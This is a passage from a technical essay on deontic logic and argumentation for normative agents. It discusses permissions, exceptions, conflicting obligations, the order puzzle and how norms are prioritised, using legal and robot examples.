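3. An obligation survives in any narrower context where it is still possible to fulfil it. So if the grade is B, C or D, it ought to be A or C.
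4. Since A is now impossible, the grade ought to be C.

The student who cannot get an A therefore has a duty to get a C, even though a B is available and better. Kjos-Hanssen checked his results with Lean, a program for verifying proofs, so the problem comes from the principles rather than from an error in reasoning. The strongest form of the system's 1997 version has a worse problem. He proves that if it contains any obligation that can be violated, there is only one bad possible world, and the only such obligation is to avoid that world. This version therefore cannot distinguish a gentle murder from a brutal one.

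The 2008 schemes do not yield the bad conclusion, because they have no rules for joining or narrowing contexts. But they give no guidance to a student who knows only that an A is out of reach, because he does not know whether either norm's condition holds. The chain A ⊗ B ⊗ C ⊗ D would imply that he should aim for a B. The operator works well here as a ranking of options, even though a B hardly compensates for a missing A.

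The three kinds of duty also differ when an apparent violation turns out to be an exception. If the customer had agreed to a later delivery, or the library had extended the loan, there was no violation. The courier then owes no refund and the borrower owes no fine, so both norms should have the violation as their condition. If Jones is in hospital and has been excused from helping, he has violated nothing, but he still ought not to tell his neighbours that he is coming, because they would wait for him. Chisholm's third sentence therefore needs `not(helps)` as its condition, not `violated(obliged(helps))`. An agent that used the violation as the condition for every contrary-to-duty norm would allow an excused Jones to tell his neighbours falsely that he is coming.

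## Permissions that undercut obligations

The 2008 paper handles exceptions, such as the one that excuses Jones when he is in hospital, through permissions. It has two schemes for this:

⟨{}, {`permission(G)`}, {}, {}, {`obliged(not(G))`}⟩

⟨{}, {`permission(not(G))`}, {}, {}, {`obliged(G)`}⟩

A permission to bring about G undercuts a prohibition of G, and a permission to leave G undone undercuts an obligation to bring it about. The paper needs both schemes because its language does not cancel double negations.

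### What the permission attacks

The last slot of each scheme contains a predicate, but the format requires a target scheme with a mapping. The algorithm that draws the attack links looks for undercut targets only among scheme instances. It would find no match for `obliged(not(G))`, so a permission has no effect in the schemes as printed.

There are two natural ways to correct this. On the *removal reading*, the permission attacks the obligation itself. The predicate then belongs in the Attacks slot:

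⟨{}, {`permission(G)`}, {}, {`obliged(not(G))`}, {}⟩

On one reading, an agent that accepts the permission rejects the obligation and everything that depends on it. On the *blocking reading*, the permission undercuts the honouring scheme, with `not(G)` as the obligatory condition. The agent still accepts the obligation but no longer reasons as though it will comply.

The blocking reading is probably the intended one. According to the paper, a permission stops the "obligation argument scheme" from coming into force, which presumably means the honouring scheme. The priority scheme, whose target is given in full, also undercuts the honouring scheme. In the worked example, the agent accepts both a prohibition and a permission to do the forbidden thing, which could not happen if the permission attacked the prohibition. But this reading gives the wrong answer as soon as someone uses a permission.

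### A fence by the sea

Prakken and Sergot, who also introduced the pragmatic oddity, devised a set of rules for holiday cottages that shows the problem:

- There must be no fence.
- If there is a fence, it must be white.
- If the cottage is by the sea, there may be a fence.

The rule about white fences resembles the earlier rule about lights for vans in the yard, and it does not excuse an owner who has broken the prohibition, but the seaside rule is an exception. An agent that treats both rules as exceptions excuses anyone who paints an illegal fence white, while one that treats neither as an exception penalises seaside owners for something they were allowed to do.

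In the 2008 format, the rules become:

- `implies(cottage, obliged(not(fence)))`
- `implies(fence, obliged(whiteFence))`
- `implies(bySea, permission(fence))`

For an inland cottage with a fence, the facts are `cottage` and `fence`. The agent derives the prohibition, uses the scheme added earlier for prohibitions to record a violation, and derives the duty to have a white fence. No permission is involved, so both readings give this result.

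With the fact `bySea` added, `permission(fence)` attacks `obliged(not(fence))` on the removal reading, and nothing attacks the permission. The prohibition is defeated, so the violation scheme lacks a premise and the agent records no violation. The fence must still be white, because that duty depends on `fence`, not on a violation.

On the blocking reading, the prohibition still holds. The permission stops the agent from inferring `not(fence)`, but the fact `fence` already defeats that inference, so the permission makes no difference. Both premises of the violation scheme hold, and the agent records a violation by an owner who did what the seaside rule allows. If another norm imposes a fine for violations, the agent concludes that the owner owes it.

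The blocking reading helps before there is a fence, because an agent that no longer predicts `not(fence)` can consider building one. But when the agent works out what would follow from building, it still predicts a violation. If it counts violations against a plan, it will count this one even though the fence is permitted.

On the removal reading, a permission cannot remove a prohibition that the designer has stored as a fact, because one of the earlier repairs protected facts from attack. In the cottage rules, the agent derives the prohibition from `cottage`, so the prohibition is open to attack. A designer should store any prohibition that may have exceptions in this conditional form.

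A permission can be too narrow to match the prohibition. *Deontic Closure and Conflict in Legal Reasoning*, by Governatori and Mullins, considers a law against camping at any time and another law that permits camping on a Tuesday. `permission(campTuesday)` removes only `obliged(not(campTuesday))`, but the agent has `obliged(not(camp))`. Anyone who camps on a Tuesday is camping, so the agent records a violation. Governatori and Mullins would let a prohibition extend by default to its special cases, and they use the permission to stop it from extending to Tuesdays. But the general prohibition remains, so an agent looking for violations would still find one. It is safer to make the day a condition, as in `implies(tuesday, permission(camp))`, so that the whole prohibition lapses, but only on Tuesdays.

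A designer can also make permissions too easy to obtain by adding two principles of standard deontic logic as schemes: whatever is obligatory is permitted, and whatever a permitted act entails is permitted. An inland owner who has put up a fence ought to have a white fence. It follows that she may have a white fence, and therefore that she may have a fence. On the removal reading, this last permission cancels the prohibition on fences, so building a fence makes it legal. Making the duty to paint depend on the violation does not solve the problem, because the chain of inferences would then attack the prohibition it started from, and the agent would accept neither the prohibition nor the violation.

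### Excusing the breach

In Oren's 2013 model of states and deadlines, by contrast, a permission leaves the obligation in place but prevents a breach from counting as a violation. The seaside owner therefore commits no violation, and a norm that fines violators does not apply to her.

In this model, each permission has a creditor, the agent or group that grants it, and affects only what that creditor can count as a violation. If a courier owes a delivery to both a shop and a customer, the shop can excuse him from its own claim but not from the customer's. In the 2008 format, by contrast, `permission(not(delivered))` cancels every obligation to deliver, regardless of who granted the permission.

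Permissions also run until a deadline. Let P be the proposition that the courier has permission not to deliver. A permission until noon is the formula A(P U noon), which requires P to hold in every state before noon but does not require it to hold at noon. But the formula for an obligation to deliver by noon uses the value of P at noon. So a courier with permission until noon can still be in violation at noon. The permission is certain to excuse him only if it lasts longer than the obligation.

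Oren's argument schemes treat the violation and the excuse as separate steps. One scheme is an argument against a course of action on the grounds that, in the absence of permissions, it violates a norm that an alternative respects. Another is the reply that a permission derogates the violation. Oren notes that one scheme could cover both steps and that he separates them only for the sake of explanation. Separating them helps an agent explain itself, because the agent can cite both the rule that seems to forbid the fence and the permission that excuses it.

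To get the same effect in the 2008 format, a designer can add a default to the violation scheme for prohibitions:

⟨{`not(permission(G))`}, {`obliged(not(G))`, `G`}, {`violated(obliged(not(G)))`}, {}, {}⟩

The original violation scheme needs the default `not(permission(not(G)))`. For a seaside cottage, the options then compare as follows:

| Effect of the permission | Prohibition on the fence | Violation once the fence is up |
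|---|---|---|
| Removes the obligation | Rejected | None |
| Blocks only the honouring scheme | Accepted | Recorded |
| Blocks the honouring and violation schemes | Accepted | None |

Removing the obligation and blocking both schemes give the same verdict on the owner, but they differ if the agent uses its obligations for anything else. For example, if an agent only blocks the schemes and then passes a list of its obligations to a planner, the list will still include a prohibition from which the agent is exempt, and the planner will avoid building a fence. Removing the obligation is better for such an agent.

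### Strong and weak permission

The seaside rule grants a strong permission because it explicitly allows the fence. It is also a derogation, a norm that cancels another norm in some of the cases that norm would otherwise cover. In a village with no rule about fences, residents have only a weak permission to build them, because no norm forbids it.

The difference can affect what else someone has to do. Governatori and Mullins illustrate this with three provisions about Italian tax:

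- Anyone who lives in Italy for more than 183 consecutive days in a twelve-month period must pay Italian tax on her worldwide income.
- A citizen of a country that has a mutual tax treaty with Italy is exempt if she keeps her fiscal residence in that country.
- Anyone who is exempt for some other reason, and elects not to pay in Italy, must declare the countries where she does pay.

Suppose a woman stays for 200 days and meets the conditions of the treaty exemption. She has a strong permission not to pay and need not declare anything. Her sister stays for 100 days, so the duty to pay never arises. The sister has only a weak permission and must make the declaration. An agent that recorded only that both women were permitted not to pay could not tell which of them had to make the declaration.

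An act that falls just outside an explicit prohibition can be weakly permitted. Governatori and Rotolo, in *Deontic Argumentation*, mention an Italian law that punishes a public officer for intentionally signing a forged document. The prohibition doesn't cover an officer who signs without knowing that the document is forged, so they call her act weakly permitted, although no norm authorises it.

The 2008 paper has no scheme for weak permission. One could add:

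⟨{`not(obliged(not(G)))`}, {`action(G)`}, {`weaklyPermitted(G)`}, {}, {}⟩

The scheme includes the premise `action(G)` because the algorithm assigns values to variables only by matching premises. The designer has to list the actions and provide a counterpart of the scheme for omissions, such as not paying tax.

Governatori, Rotolo and Riveret (2018), in *A Deontic Argumentation Framework based on Deontic Defeasible Logic*, derive both kinds of permission within the family of logics that contains the ⊗ operator for reparation. Their arguments are trees, in which rules connect premises to conclusions. A strong permission comes from a permission rule, such as

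bySea ⇒ₚ fence

An obligation and a permission to do the contrary attack each other in this framework, so the seaside rule must also outrank the prohibition. A permission in the 2008 scheme needs no such ranking. A rule can also contain a chain of permissions, in which a later permission takes effect if a prohibition defeats the earlier one. For example, a council might permit a wooden fence or, where wood is prohibited, a hedge.

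No rule produces a weak permission, so it can appear in an argument only as an assumption, at a leaf of the argument's tree. Whether the assumption is justified depends on arguments outside the tree about the contrary obligation. Governatori and colleagues collect the other arguments that an argument depends on in what they call an agglomeration set. They accept the argument only if arguments already accepted counter every attack on the set's members.

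The framework also has defeaters, rules that can block a conclusion but not establish one. If the seaside rule were a defeater, it would stop the agent from concluding that a seaside fence is forbidden but would not explicitly permit the fence, so the fence would be only weakly permitted. A drafter who wants an exemption to count as an authorisation therefore needs a permission rule.

### When two obligations conflict

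Weak permission requires only that the agent fail to derive the contrary obligation. The agent may fail because it finds no argument for the obligation, or because it finds one that it can neither accept nor reject. *Weak Permission is not Well-Founded, Grounded and Stable* (Governatori, 2024) shows that several standard semantics do not capture weak permission correctly in the second case.

Governatori bases his example on a real dispute. In 2019 the Italian government banned the Sea Watch 3, a ship run by a non-governmental organisation, from rescuing migrants in Italy's contiguous zone. Maritime law requires a ship near a vessel in distress to assist it. As he describes the law, ships that are permitted not to assist must alert the authorities and keep clear of the rescue area. Suppose the Sea Watch 3 finds a migrant boat in distress in the zone, alerts the authorities and stays. Whether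 it has broken the rule about keeping clear depends on whether it was permitted not to assist.

No norm explicitly permits the ship to refrain from assisting. But if the duty to assist and the ban block each other, and nothing settles which prevails, then no duty to assist has been established. The ship may therefore refrain, by the definition of weak permission.

Four arguments are enough to test this. Let O(assist) and O(¬assist) be the arguments for the two obligations, and W(assist) and W(¬assist) the arguments for the two weak permissions. O(assist) attacks O(¬assist) and W(¬assist), and O(¬assist) attacks O(assist) and W(assist). Every argument has an attacker, so the grounded extension is empty. There are two stable extensions, {O(assist), W(assist)} and {O(¬assist), W(¬assist)}. They share no arguments, so a sceptical reasoner, which accepts only arguments in every stable extension,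 also accepts nothing. It accepts neither the duty to assist nor the weak permission to refrain, although the permission is supposed to be just the absence of the duty.

W(¬assist) requires the agent to reject O(assist), but these semantics leave O(assist) undecided. The same happens in logic programming under the well-founded semantics, which makes each statement true, false or undefined. The two obligations and the weak permissions are all undefined. In the 2018 framework, two arguments that attack each other are neither justified nor rejected, so it also left the matter open.

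The 2008 schemes give the ship no weak permission for a different reason. Opposite obligations do not attack each other in that format, so the agent accepts both, and each defeats the weak permission to act against it. This result is at least coherent, because the obligations that rule out the permissions are accepted. Governatori's problem would return if a designer added attacks between opposite obligations.

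Governatori and Rotolo (2025), in another version of *Deontic Argumentation*, propose a semantics that restores weak permission. It proceeds in rounds and keeps one list of accepted arguments and another of rejected ones:

- The agent accepts an ordinary argument if it has accepted its premises and every attacker depends on a premise that has failed.
- It rejects an ordinary argument if it has rejected one of its premises, or if an attacker has only accepted premises.
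- It accepts a weak permission if it has rejected every argument for the contrary obligation, and rejects the permission if it has accepted one.

An attacking argument can thus defeat an obligation even if the agent doesn't accept the argument itself, as long as the agent accepts its premises. The agent accepts the premises of both O(assist) and O(¬assist), so each defeats the other and the agent rejects both. It then accepts W(assist) and W(¬assist).

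The published definition is looser than this summary because it lets an agent disregard any attacker it has rejected, for whatever reason. Each obligation would then become acceptable in the next round because the agent had rejected the other, so both would be accepted as well as rejected. This contradicts the paper's theorem that no argument is both. The paper's prose explanation lets an agent disregard an attacker only if the attacker's premises fail, and with that restriction the example works as intended.

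Governatori and Rotolo give legal grounds for rejecting both conflicting obligations. If both held, the law would punish someone whatever she did, even for obeying it. If a court later chose one, it would in effect change the law retroactively, since nobody could have known the choice when acting. Governatori and Mullins add that a judge cannot leave open whether an act was permitted when another norm depends on the answer.

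These are good reasons not to punish someone for failing to do the impossible, but weaker reasons for deriving further duties from the conflict. Once the Sea Watch 3 has a weak permission to refrain from assisting, it must keep clear of the rescue area. It also has a weak permission to assist, but it cannot use that permission without breaching the duty to keep clear. So the ban takes precedence in practice, although nothing ranked it above maritime law. An Italian tribunal later decided that maritime law prevailed.

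The result also depends on the wording of the rule. According to Governatori and Rotolo, a rule that has permission as a condition normally covers both strong and weak permission, but wording such as "authorised" indicates strong permission and "not forbidden" indicates weak permission. If only ships authorised to refrain had to keep clear, the Sea Watch 3 could stay. Governatori and Rotolo also hold that norms from different legal systems do not cancel each other, so a national decree and international maritime law may not cancel each other.

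Conflicting promises are a harder case for this semantics. If a promise to meet Jones and a promise not to meet him cancel each other, the person who made both is bound by neither. An artificial agent could then escape an inconvenient commitment by making the opposite commitment to someone else. When an agent has brought conflicting obligations on itself, it seems better to keep both, as the 2008 schemes do, and record whichever it violates.

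Governatori and Mullins keep both obligations when the conflict is indirect. They cite a 1990 case in which a company planned to carry out two contracts with two ships, the Super Servant 1 and the Super Servant 2. After the Super Servant 2 sank, the company could fulfil only one contract, and the court ordered it to pay damages for the other. Neither contract forbade what the other required, so in Governatori and Mullins's view both obligations held. But if the company had promised one customer to use the Super Servant 1 and another not to use it, the conflict would have been direct, and in their view neither obligation would have held. It is hard to see why a direct conflict should release the company from both obligations.

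### Permissions with nothing to cancel

If a village has no rule about fences, `permission(fence)` has nothing to undercut in the 2008 schemes. A permission is therefore arguably redundant unless there is already an obligation for it to cancel. Oren accepts this for his own model, saying that a permission makes little sense without an obligation or a prohibition.

The objection overlooks norms that have permissions as conditions. Governatori and Mullins point out that a right can permit one person to do something and thereby impose a duty on someone else. For example, the village could adopt this norm:

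`implies(permission(fence), obliged(neighbourLeavesFence))`

The permission then gives the neighbour a duty not to interfere, even if no one has ever prohibited fences.

A permission can also protect against later prohibitions. Suppose the village explicitly permits fences, and a new council later prohibits them. The order in which norms are added makes no difference to the algorithm, so on the removal reading the old permission cancels the new prohibition. A weak permission would not protect the residents, since it disappears as soon as there is a prohibition.

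However, this protection covers only prohibitions that match the permission exactly. If the council prohibits all garden structures, `permission(fence)` does not match `obliged(not(structure))`. A fence is a structure, so its owner is now in violation despite her permission, even though the prohibition doesn't mention fences.

Input/output logic has a notion of permission for this situation. Makinson and van der Torre distinguished three kinds. *Negative permission* is weak permission. *Static positive permission* covers whatever follows from the actual obligations plus one explicit permission treated as an obligation. We may use only one permission at a time, so a permission to drink and a permission to drive do not add up to a permission to do both at once. *Dynamic positive permission* covers whatever the authorities could not forbid without also forbidding something already permitted.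 Olszewski, Parent and van der Torre later studied these permissions in input/output systems that include a consistency check.

Having a garden structure is dynamically permitted in the village because a ban on structures would imply a ban on fences, which are permitted. Before adopting a norm, the council could check whether it conflicts with an existing permission, and a designer could do the same before adding a norm to an agent's knowledge base. If they conflict, the designer can add an exception for fences or openly withdraw the permission.

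Withdrawing a permission is awkward in the 2008 format. If a council permits fences and later prohibits them, the old permission cancels the new prohibition, so someone has to delete the permission from the knowledge base. Whether an old permission should survive a new prohibition depends on who issued each and when, but the permission schemes include neither factor.

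## Priority between conflicting norms

The permission schemes take no account of how important a norm is. The last of the 2008 paper's six schemes does let an agent compare norms. It uses the predicate `higherPriority(obliged(A), obliged(B))`, which means that the agent values its obligation to bring about A above its obligation to bring about B. As printed, the scheme amounts to

⟨{}, {`obliged(A)`, `higherPriority(obliged(A), obliged(B))`}, {}, {}, {the honouring scheme, with `A` for `G`}⟩

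According to the surrounding text, an agent that ranks one norm above another will not try to follow the lower one. So the undercut is meant to block the step from `obliged(B)` to `B`.

Unlike an exception, the scheme leaves `obliged(B)` in place. If the agent fails to bring about B, the failure still counts as a violation, and duties that depend on that violation can still arise.

### Two faults in the printed scheme

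Suppose a hospital robot ought to deliver a blood sample and ought to collect the linen, and the sample matters more. The robot's facts are `obliged(sample)`, `obliged(linen)` and `higherPriority(obliged(sample), obliged(linen))`.

The honouring scheme has one variable, G, and the printed undercut sets it to A, the condition that the *higher* norm requires. So the robot stops inferring `sample` and goes on inferring `linen`. It fetches the sheets and leaves the blood behind. To match the text, the undercut has to set G to B. (The printed copy of the honouring scheme also lacks the assumption that the agent has not ignored the obligation, so strictly it matches none of the agent's schemes.)

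With G set to B, the robot delivers the sample but doesn't plan to collect the linen, even if it has time to do both. No premise requires the two norms to conflict. If a designer put all of an agent's norms in a single ranking, the agent would follow only the top one.

The scheme therefore needs another premise:

⟨{}, {`obliged(A)`, `higherPriority(obliged(A), obliged(B))`, `conflict(A, B)`}, {}, {}, {the honouring scheme, with `B` for `G`}⟩

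`conflict(A, B)` means that the agent cannot bring about both A and B. The designer can add schemes that infer a conflict whenever the agent has both `obliged(G)` and `obliged(not(G))`. Other conflicts depend on circumstances. Delivering the sample may conflict with delivering the linen only when the lift is broken and both are due by ten. To find such conflicts, the agent can ignore the ranking, suppose that it follows both norms, and check whether the consequences contradict each other. A janitor whose only mop is behind an alarmed door would find that cleaning the floor sets off the alarm.

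*Arguing About Constitutive and Regulative Norms* (Pigozzi and van der Torre, 2018) defines attack so that one argument attacks another only if their contents are jointly inconsistent and the attacker ranks at least as high as its target. The ranking therefore has no effect on duties that an agent can fulfil together.

### When the higher norm falls

The 2008 paper claims that if something defeats the higher norm, the lower one applies again without anyone having to restore it. Suppose the lift is broken, and the laboratory then gives the robot permission not to deliver the sample. If the permission removes the obligation, the priority scheme loses the premise `obliged(sample)`, so its undercut has no support and the robot collects the linen. Simon's remark about Herbert reinstated the inference about swans in the same way.

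However, a higher norm can also fail without a permission. Pigozzi and van der Torre distinguish *norm reinstatement*, where a third norm overrides the higher one, from *factual reinstatement*, where a fact blocks it. Even with both corrections, the 2008 scheme provides neither kind of reinstatement.

To see why norm reinstatement fails, suppose a robot has three duties, in descending order of rank: to deliver a sample to ward three, to wait at the front desk for a visitor, and to collect the linen from ward three. Waiting at the desk conflicts with the other two duties, but those are compatible, so the robot should go to the ward and do both jobs there. However, the priority scheme blocks only the honouring of `obliged(waits)`, not the obligation itself. The obligation therefore still blocks collecting the linen, and the robot returns from the ward without it because of a duty it isn't going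 to fulfil.

Factual reinstatement fails for the same reason. If the visitor came and went while nobody was at the desk, the robot can no longer fulfil its duty to wait. The repaired schemes rightly keep the obligation and record the violation, but the obligation then still blocks the linen task.

The honouring scheme already assumes `not(ignored(obliged(G)))`, which suggests a better repair:

⟨{`not(ignored(obliged(A)))`, `not(violated(obliged(A)))`}, {`obliged(A)`, `higherPriority(obliged(A), obliged(B))`, `conflict(A, B)`}, {`ignored(obliged(B))`}, {}, {}⟩

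The agent now concludes that it will ignore the lower norm, and this conclusion defeats the honouring step without an undercut. In the example, the duty to deliver the sample yields `ignored(obliged(waits))`. This contradicts an assumption in the next use of the scheme, where waiting would have blocked collecting the linen, so the robot collects it. A recorded violation of the duty to wait has the same effect. Only violations recorded before the agent applies the honouring scheme should count. Otherwise, the agent could defend the lower norm by supposing it would honour that norm and then predicting a violation of the higher one.

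It is less clear that the lower norm should always be reinstated. Pigozzi and van der Torre prove that their theory satisfies both kinds of reinstatement, but they also report an earlier argument by van der Torre and Tan that reinstatement is right for prima facie obligations and sometimes wrong for obligations under uncertainty. In their example, an admissions committee must treat all applications equally. Under a stronger norm, an applicant who has committed hate speech should not get equal treatment and should not become a prospective student. Under the strongest norm, an applicant whom a court has already dealt with for hate speech should become a prospective student. This contradicts only half of the second norm but defeats all of it, so the duty of equal treatment is reinstated.

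That seems fair to the applicant, but norms with the same structure can be dangerous. Suppose a cleaning robot ought to use bleach, but ought to use neither bleach nor acid on an unidentified stain, and ought to use acid if the stain contains limescale. If the third norm defeats the second and so reinstates the first, the robot will mix bleach with acid and release chlorine gas. The designer can prevent this by storing the bans on bleach and acid as separate norms, so that the limescale norm overrides only the ban on acid.

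### The order puzzle

When one duty triggers another, knowing the rank of every norm may still not settle what to do. Liao, Oren and colleagues (2017), in *Prioritized Norms in Formal Argumentation*, compare three procedures on a standard example, the order puzzle. Corporal O'Reilly has three superiors. The Captain, who dislikes the cold, orders that the heating be on in winter. The Major, who wants to save energy, orders that the window stay shut in winter. The Colonel, who dislikes being too warm, orders that the window be open whenever the heating is on. Let *w* mean that it is winter, *h* that the heating is on and *o* that the window is open. Written as pairs of a condition and a duty, as in input/output logic, the norms are:

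- (*w*, *h*), rank 1, from the Captain
- (*w*, ¬*o*), rank 2, from the Major
- (*h*, *o*), rank 3, from the Colonel

It is winter, and nothing else is given.

*Greedy* repeatedly applies the highest-ranked norm whose condition holds and whose conclusion contradicts nothing accepted so far, much as BOID does. The Colonel's order does not apply at first, because its condition is not among the facts. So the procedure applies the Major's order, which gives ¬*o*, and then the Captain's, which gives *h*. The Colonel's condition now holds, but *o* would contradict ¬*o*. The result is {*h*, ¬*o*}. (The printed definition only checks whether *o* and ¬*o* are both present already, so it would let the Colonel's order through. The paper's informal description and its worked example use the correct test.)

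*Reduction* starts from a guess about the final result. It takes every norm whose condition is in the facts or the guess, deletes the condition, and runs Greedy on the resulting unconditional norms. The guess succeeds if Greedy returns it. If we guess {*h*, *o*}, all three conditions hold, so the norms become *h* with rank 1, ¬*o* with rank 2 and *o* with rank 3. Greedy picks *o*, rejects ¬*o* and adds *h*, so the guess succeeds. If we guess {*h*, ¬*o*}, we get the same three unconditional norms and Greedy again returns {*h*, *o*}, so this guess fails, as do all others except {*h*, *o*}.

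*Optimization* goes through the norms from highest to lowest rank and keeps each one unless it would be inconsistent with the facts and the norms already kept. It keeps the Colonel's order, from which nothing follows yet, and then the Major's, which gives ¬*o*. It drops the Captain's order because adding it would give *h* and therefore *o*. The result is {¬*o*}.

| Procedure | What the corporal ought to do | Whose order he disobeys |
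|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Turn the heating on, keep the window shut | The Colonel's |
| Reduction | Turn the heating on, open the window | The Major's |
| Optimization | Keep the window shut | The Captain's, if he leaves the heating off |

Liao and colleagues say that the choice among the three procedures depends on the application. But an agent that recalculates as it acts has good reason to avoid Greedy. Suppose the corporal turns the heating on, as Greedy recommends. Now *h* is a fact, the Colonel's order applies from the outset, and under all three procedures he should open the window, which reverses the rest of Greedy's original recommendation. Following either of the other two procedures does not cause this kind of reversal.

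Optimization respects the ranking best in this example, since only the lowest-ranked order goes unfulfilled. However, it can drop a duty because of a conflict between other norms that the ranking could settle. Suppose a robot that hears an alarm ought to go to the laboratory (rank 1). If it goes, it ought to leave the ventilation on (rank 2) and also ought to turn it off (rank 3). Under Greedy and Reduction, the robot ought to go and turn the ventilation off. Optimization keeps both ventilation norms, since neither applies until the robot goes, and then drops the duty to go because it would trigger both, which leaves the robot with no duties.

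The repaired priority scheme gives the same result as Reduction on the order puzzle. The honouring scheme adds `heating`, modus ponens then yields `obliged(open)`, and this obligation outranks `obliged(not(open))`. Nothing challenges the Captain's order, just as nothing in the 2008 schemes could challenge the duty to leave a parcel at the night desk when leaving it there rang the bell, which was forbidden.

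### Weakest link and last link

Liao and colleagues also represent the three procedures as ways of ranking arguments. In their system, an argument is a chain of norms that starts from a fact. The argument for opening the window consists of the Captain's order (rank 1) followed by the Colonel's (rank 3). The argument for keeping it shut consists of the Major's order alone (rank 2). The two arguments attack each other, and the ranking determines which attack succeeds.

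Under the *last-link* principle, an argument is as strong as its final norm. The comparison is between 3 and 2, so the window should be open, as in Reduction. Under the *weakest-link* principle, an argument is as strong as its lowest-ranked norm. The comparison is then between 1 and 2, so the window should stay shut. Nothing attacks the argument for turning on the heating, so the result is the same as in Greedy. The paper proves that these matches hold in general, with stable extensions, as long as no two norms have equal rank.

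The weakest-link comparison leaves out norms that the two arguments share. In the ventilation example, both arguments begin with the duty to go to the laboratory. If that norm counted, each argument would have a weakest rank of 1 and they would tie. Without it, the comparison is between ranks 2 and 3, and the robot turns the ventilation off.

The representation of Optimization starts from the weakest-link principle and adds further defeats. When argument A defeats argument B, A also defeats the part of B that ends with B's weakest norm. The Major's order therefore defeats the Captain's order as well as the argument for opening the window. When both arguments share the weakest norm, as in the laboratory example, an extra argument defeats every argument that depends on that norm.

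The last-link principle has problems of its own, because it ignores how an argument reached its final norm. A swimming pool can illustrate one of the paper's abstract examples. On Mondays the pool ought to open (rank 1), but it also ought to stay closed (rank 2). If the pool is open, a lifeguard ought to be on duty (rank 3), and if a lifeguard is on duty, the pool ought to be open (rank 4). Reduction gives two possible results: the pool stays closed, or it opens with a lifeguard on duty. In the second result, the strongest norm supports opening the pool because a lifeguard is on duty, but the lifeguard is on duty only because the pool is open. Reduction can also give no result. In another example, six norms produce arguments that defeat one another in a cycle of three, so no stable extension exists.

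Greedy and the weakest-link principle can stop agreeing when norms have equal rank. Suppose a host ought to invite Peggy and ought to invite Ruth, and both norms have rank 1. Under two higher-ranked norms, both with rank 2, he ought not to invite Ruth if he invites Peggy, and ought not to invite Peggy if he invites Ruth. Greedy allows him to invite either one but not both. The weakest-link principle also allows him to invite both, which breaks both rank 2 norms.

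Liao and colleagues note that Greedy takes little computation, while computing Reduction and Optimization through stable extensions takes a lot for large sets of norms. For Optimization, the extra computation comes from using arguments. An agent that applies the definition directly needs only one pass through the ranked list, checking at each norm whether the conclusions it can reach contradict each other.

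### Authority, recency and specificity

The order puzzle takes its ranks from an army, where everyone knows who is in command, but most agents have to work out a ranking themselves. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2024), in *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts*, list three rules that designers commonly use, with names taken from law. *Lex superior* prefers the norm from the higher authority, *lex posterior* the more recent norm, and *lex specialis* the more specific one.

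In the 2008 format, `higherPriority` is an ordinary predicate, so an agent can derive it from such rules. For authority, the designer might write

⟨{}, {`issued(X, A)`, `issued(Y, B)`, `outranks(X, Y)`}, {`higherPriority(obliged(A), obliged(B))`}, {}, {}⟩

and for recency

⟨{`not(outranks(Y, X))`}, {`issued(X, A)`, `issued(Y, B)`, `later(A, B)`}, {`higherPriority(obliged(A), obliged(B))`}, {}, {}⟩

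The default in the second scheme makes a later order prevail unless the earlier one came from someone of higher rank. Without this default, an earlier order from the Major and a later one from the Captain would each take priority over the other.

These schemes rank obligations, even though an obligation's authority comes from the norm that produces it. If the Colonel and a private both want the window open and the Colonel's order lapses, `obliged(open)` still holds because of the private's request, but it keeps the Colonel's rank. Reduction avoids this problem by giving each conclusion the rank of the strongest norm for it that currently applies. A designer could also avoid it by naming the norm inside each obligation.

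Ranking norms by authority also helps resolve the case of the village that permits fences before a new council prohibits them. Pigozzi and van der Torre cite the legal philosopher Eugenio Bulygin's observation that once a higher authority permits something, a lower one can no longer prohibit it. Their theory also ranks permissions, and a permission defeats a prohibition only if it ranks at least as high. So a national permission for fences survives the council's ban, and a permission from the council cannot defeat a national ban.

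When two norms have equal rank, one proposal is to look at how each came to apply. This depends on *constitutive norms*, which define what counts as what. For example, a signature can count as a contract, which then creates a duty to pay. In the proposal's main example, a university requires prospective students to send a certified photocopy of their passport, but Chinese law forbids Chinese citizens to provide one. The two duties have the same rank. However, the norm that someone with a Chinese passport counts as a Chinese citizen ranks above the norm that someone who applies online counts as a prospective student, so the university has to change its procedure.

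This outcome is sensible, but the reason for it is doubtful. How firmly someone counts as a citizen has little to do with how much a citizen's duties matter. A ranking that put national law above university rules would give the same answer for a better reason. The printed definition also fails to break the tie. Its first comparison, made before constitutive norms are considered, lets an argument attack any rival of equal or lower rank, so the two arguments attack each other. Requiring a strictly higher rank in that comparison would fix this.

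Olson and colleagues base their calculus on recency. The calculus models how a listener keeps track of another person's changing wishes, and it separates what that person has said from what the listener infers. A stated obligation extends to anything more general, so if your sister says that you must help her cook, you infer that you must help. A stated prohibition extends to anything more specific, so if she says that you must not cook, you infer that you must not cook vegetables. A later statement defeats inferences from earlier ones that it contradicts.

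They prove that recency then settles every real conflict, and they call the preference for specific norms a red herring. If your sister says that you must cook on Monday and must not cook vegetables on Monday morning, the prohibition holds whichever she said first, because you can obey both statements by cooking something else. The two don't conflict, so there is no need to prefer the more specific one.

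The argument works for a general obligation and a specific prohibition. For a general prohibition and a specific obligation, the calculus makes the outcome depend on the order in which the norms are issued. If your sister forbids you to cook vegetables and later says that you must help her cook them, the obligation is an exception to the prohibition. In the reverse order, the prohibition cancels the obligation. That is plausible for a sister who has changed her mind, but not for most institutions. If a hospital has a rule that staff must admit guide dogs, and later adopts a rule that staff must not admit animals, few people would conclude that the later rule bans guide dogs, since the earlier rule is more specific.

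The calculus also mishandles duties that arise from a violation. Suppose someone says that Smith must not murder, and later that if he murders, he must do it gently. Since a gentle murder is a murder, the calculus implies that if Smith murders, he is obliged to murder. If the statements come in reverse order, the prohibition cancels the duty to be gentle. Both duties should hold in either order, as they do in the repaired 2008 schemes.

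Olson and colleagues leave merging norms from different people and institutions for later work. Giving priority to the most recent norm works poorly in such cases, because whoever spoke last would overrule everyone else.

### Stakeholders who share no ranking

In *The Jiminy Advisor*, Liao, Pardo and colleagues (2023) consider a device that has to take account of several stakeholders, such as its manufacturer, its users and the law. They propose an advisory component, called Jiminy, that represents each stakeholder by a set of norms and builds arguments from them. They do not want to settle disagreements by majority vote, and they reject a fixed ranking of stakeholders because the stakeholders may not agree on one. They compare the stakeholders to countries in international law, none of which ranks above the others.

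A Jiminy ranks the stakeholders only as a last resort. It first puts their arguments into one framework, where the attacks among them may resolve the dilemma. If they do not, it combines the stakeholders' norms, which can produce arguments that no stakeholder could have built alone. If the dilemma remains, it applies its own norms about which stakeholder takes precedence in the circumstances. For example, one such norm might give the law precedence over the other stakeholders when life is at risk.

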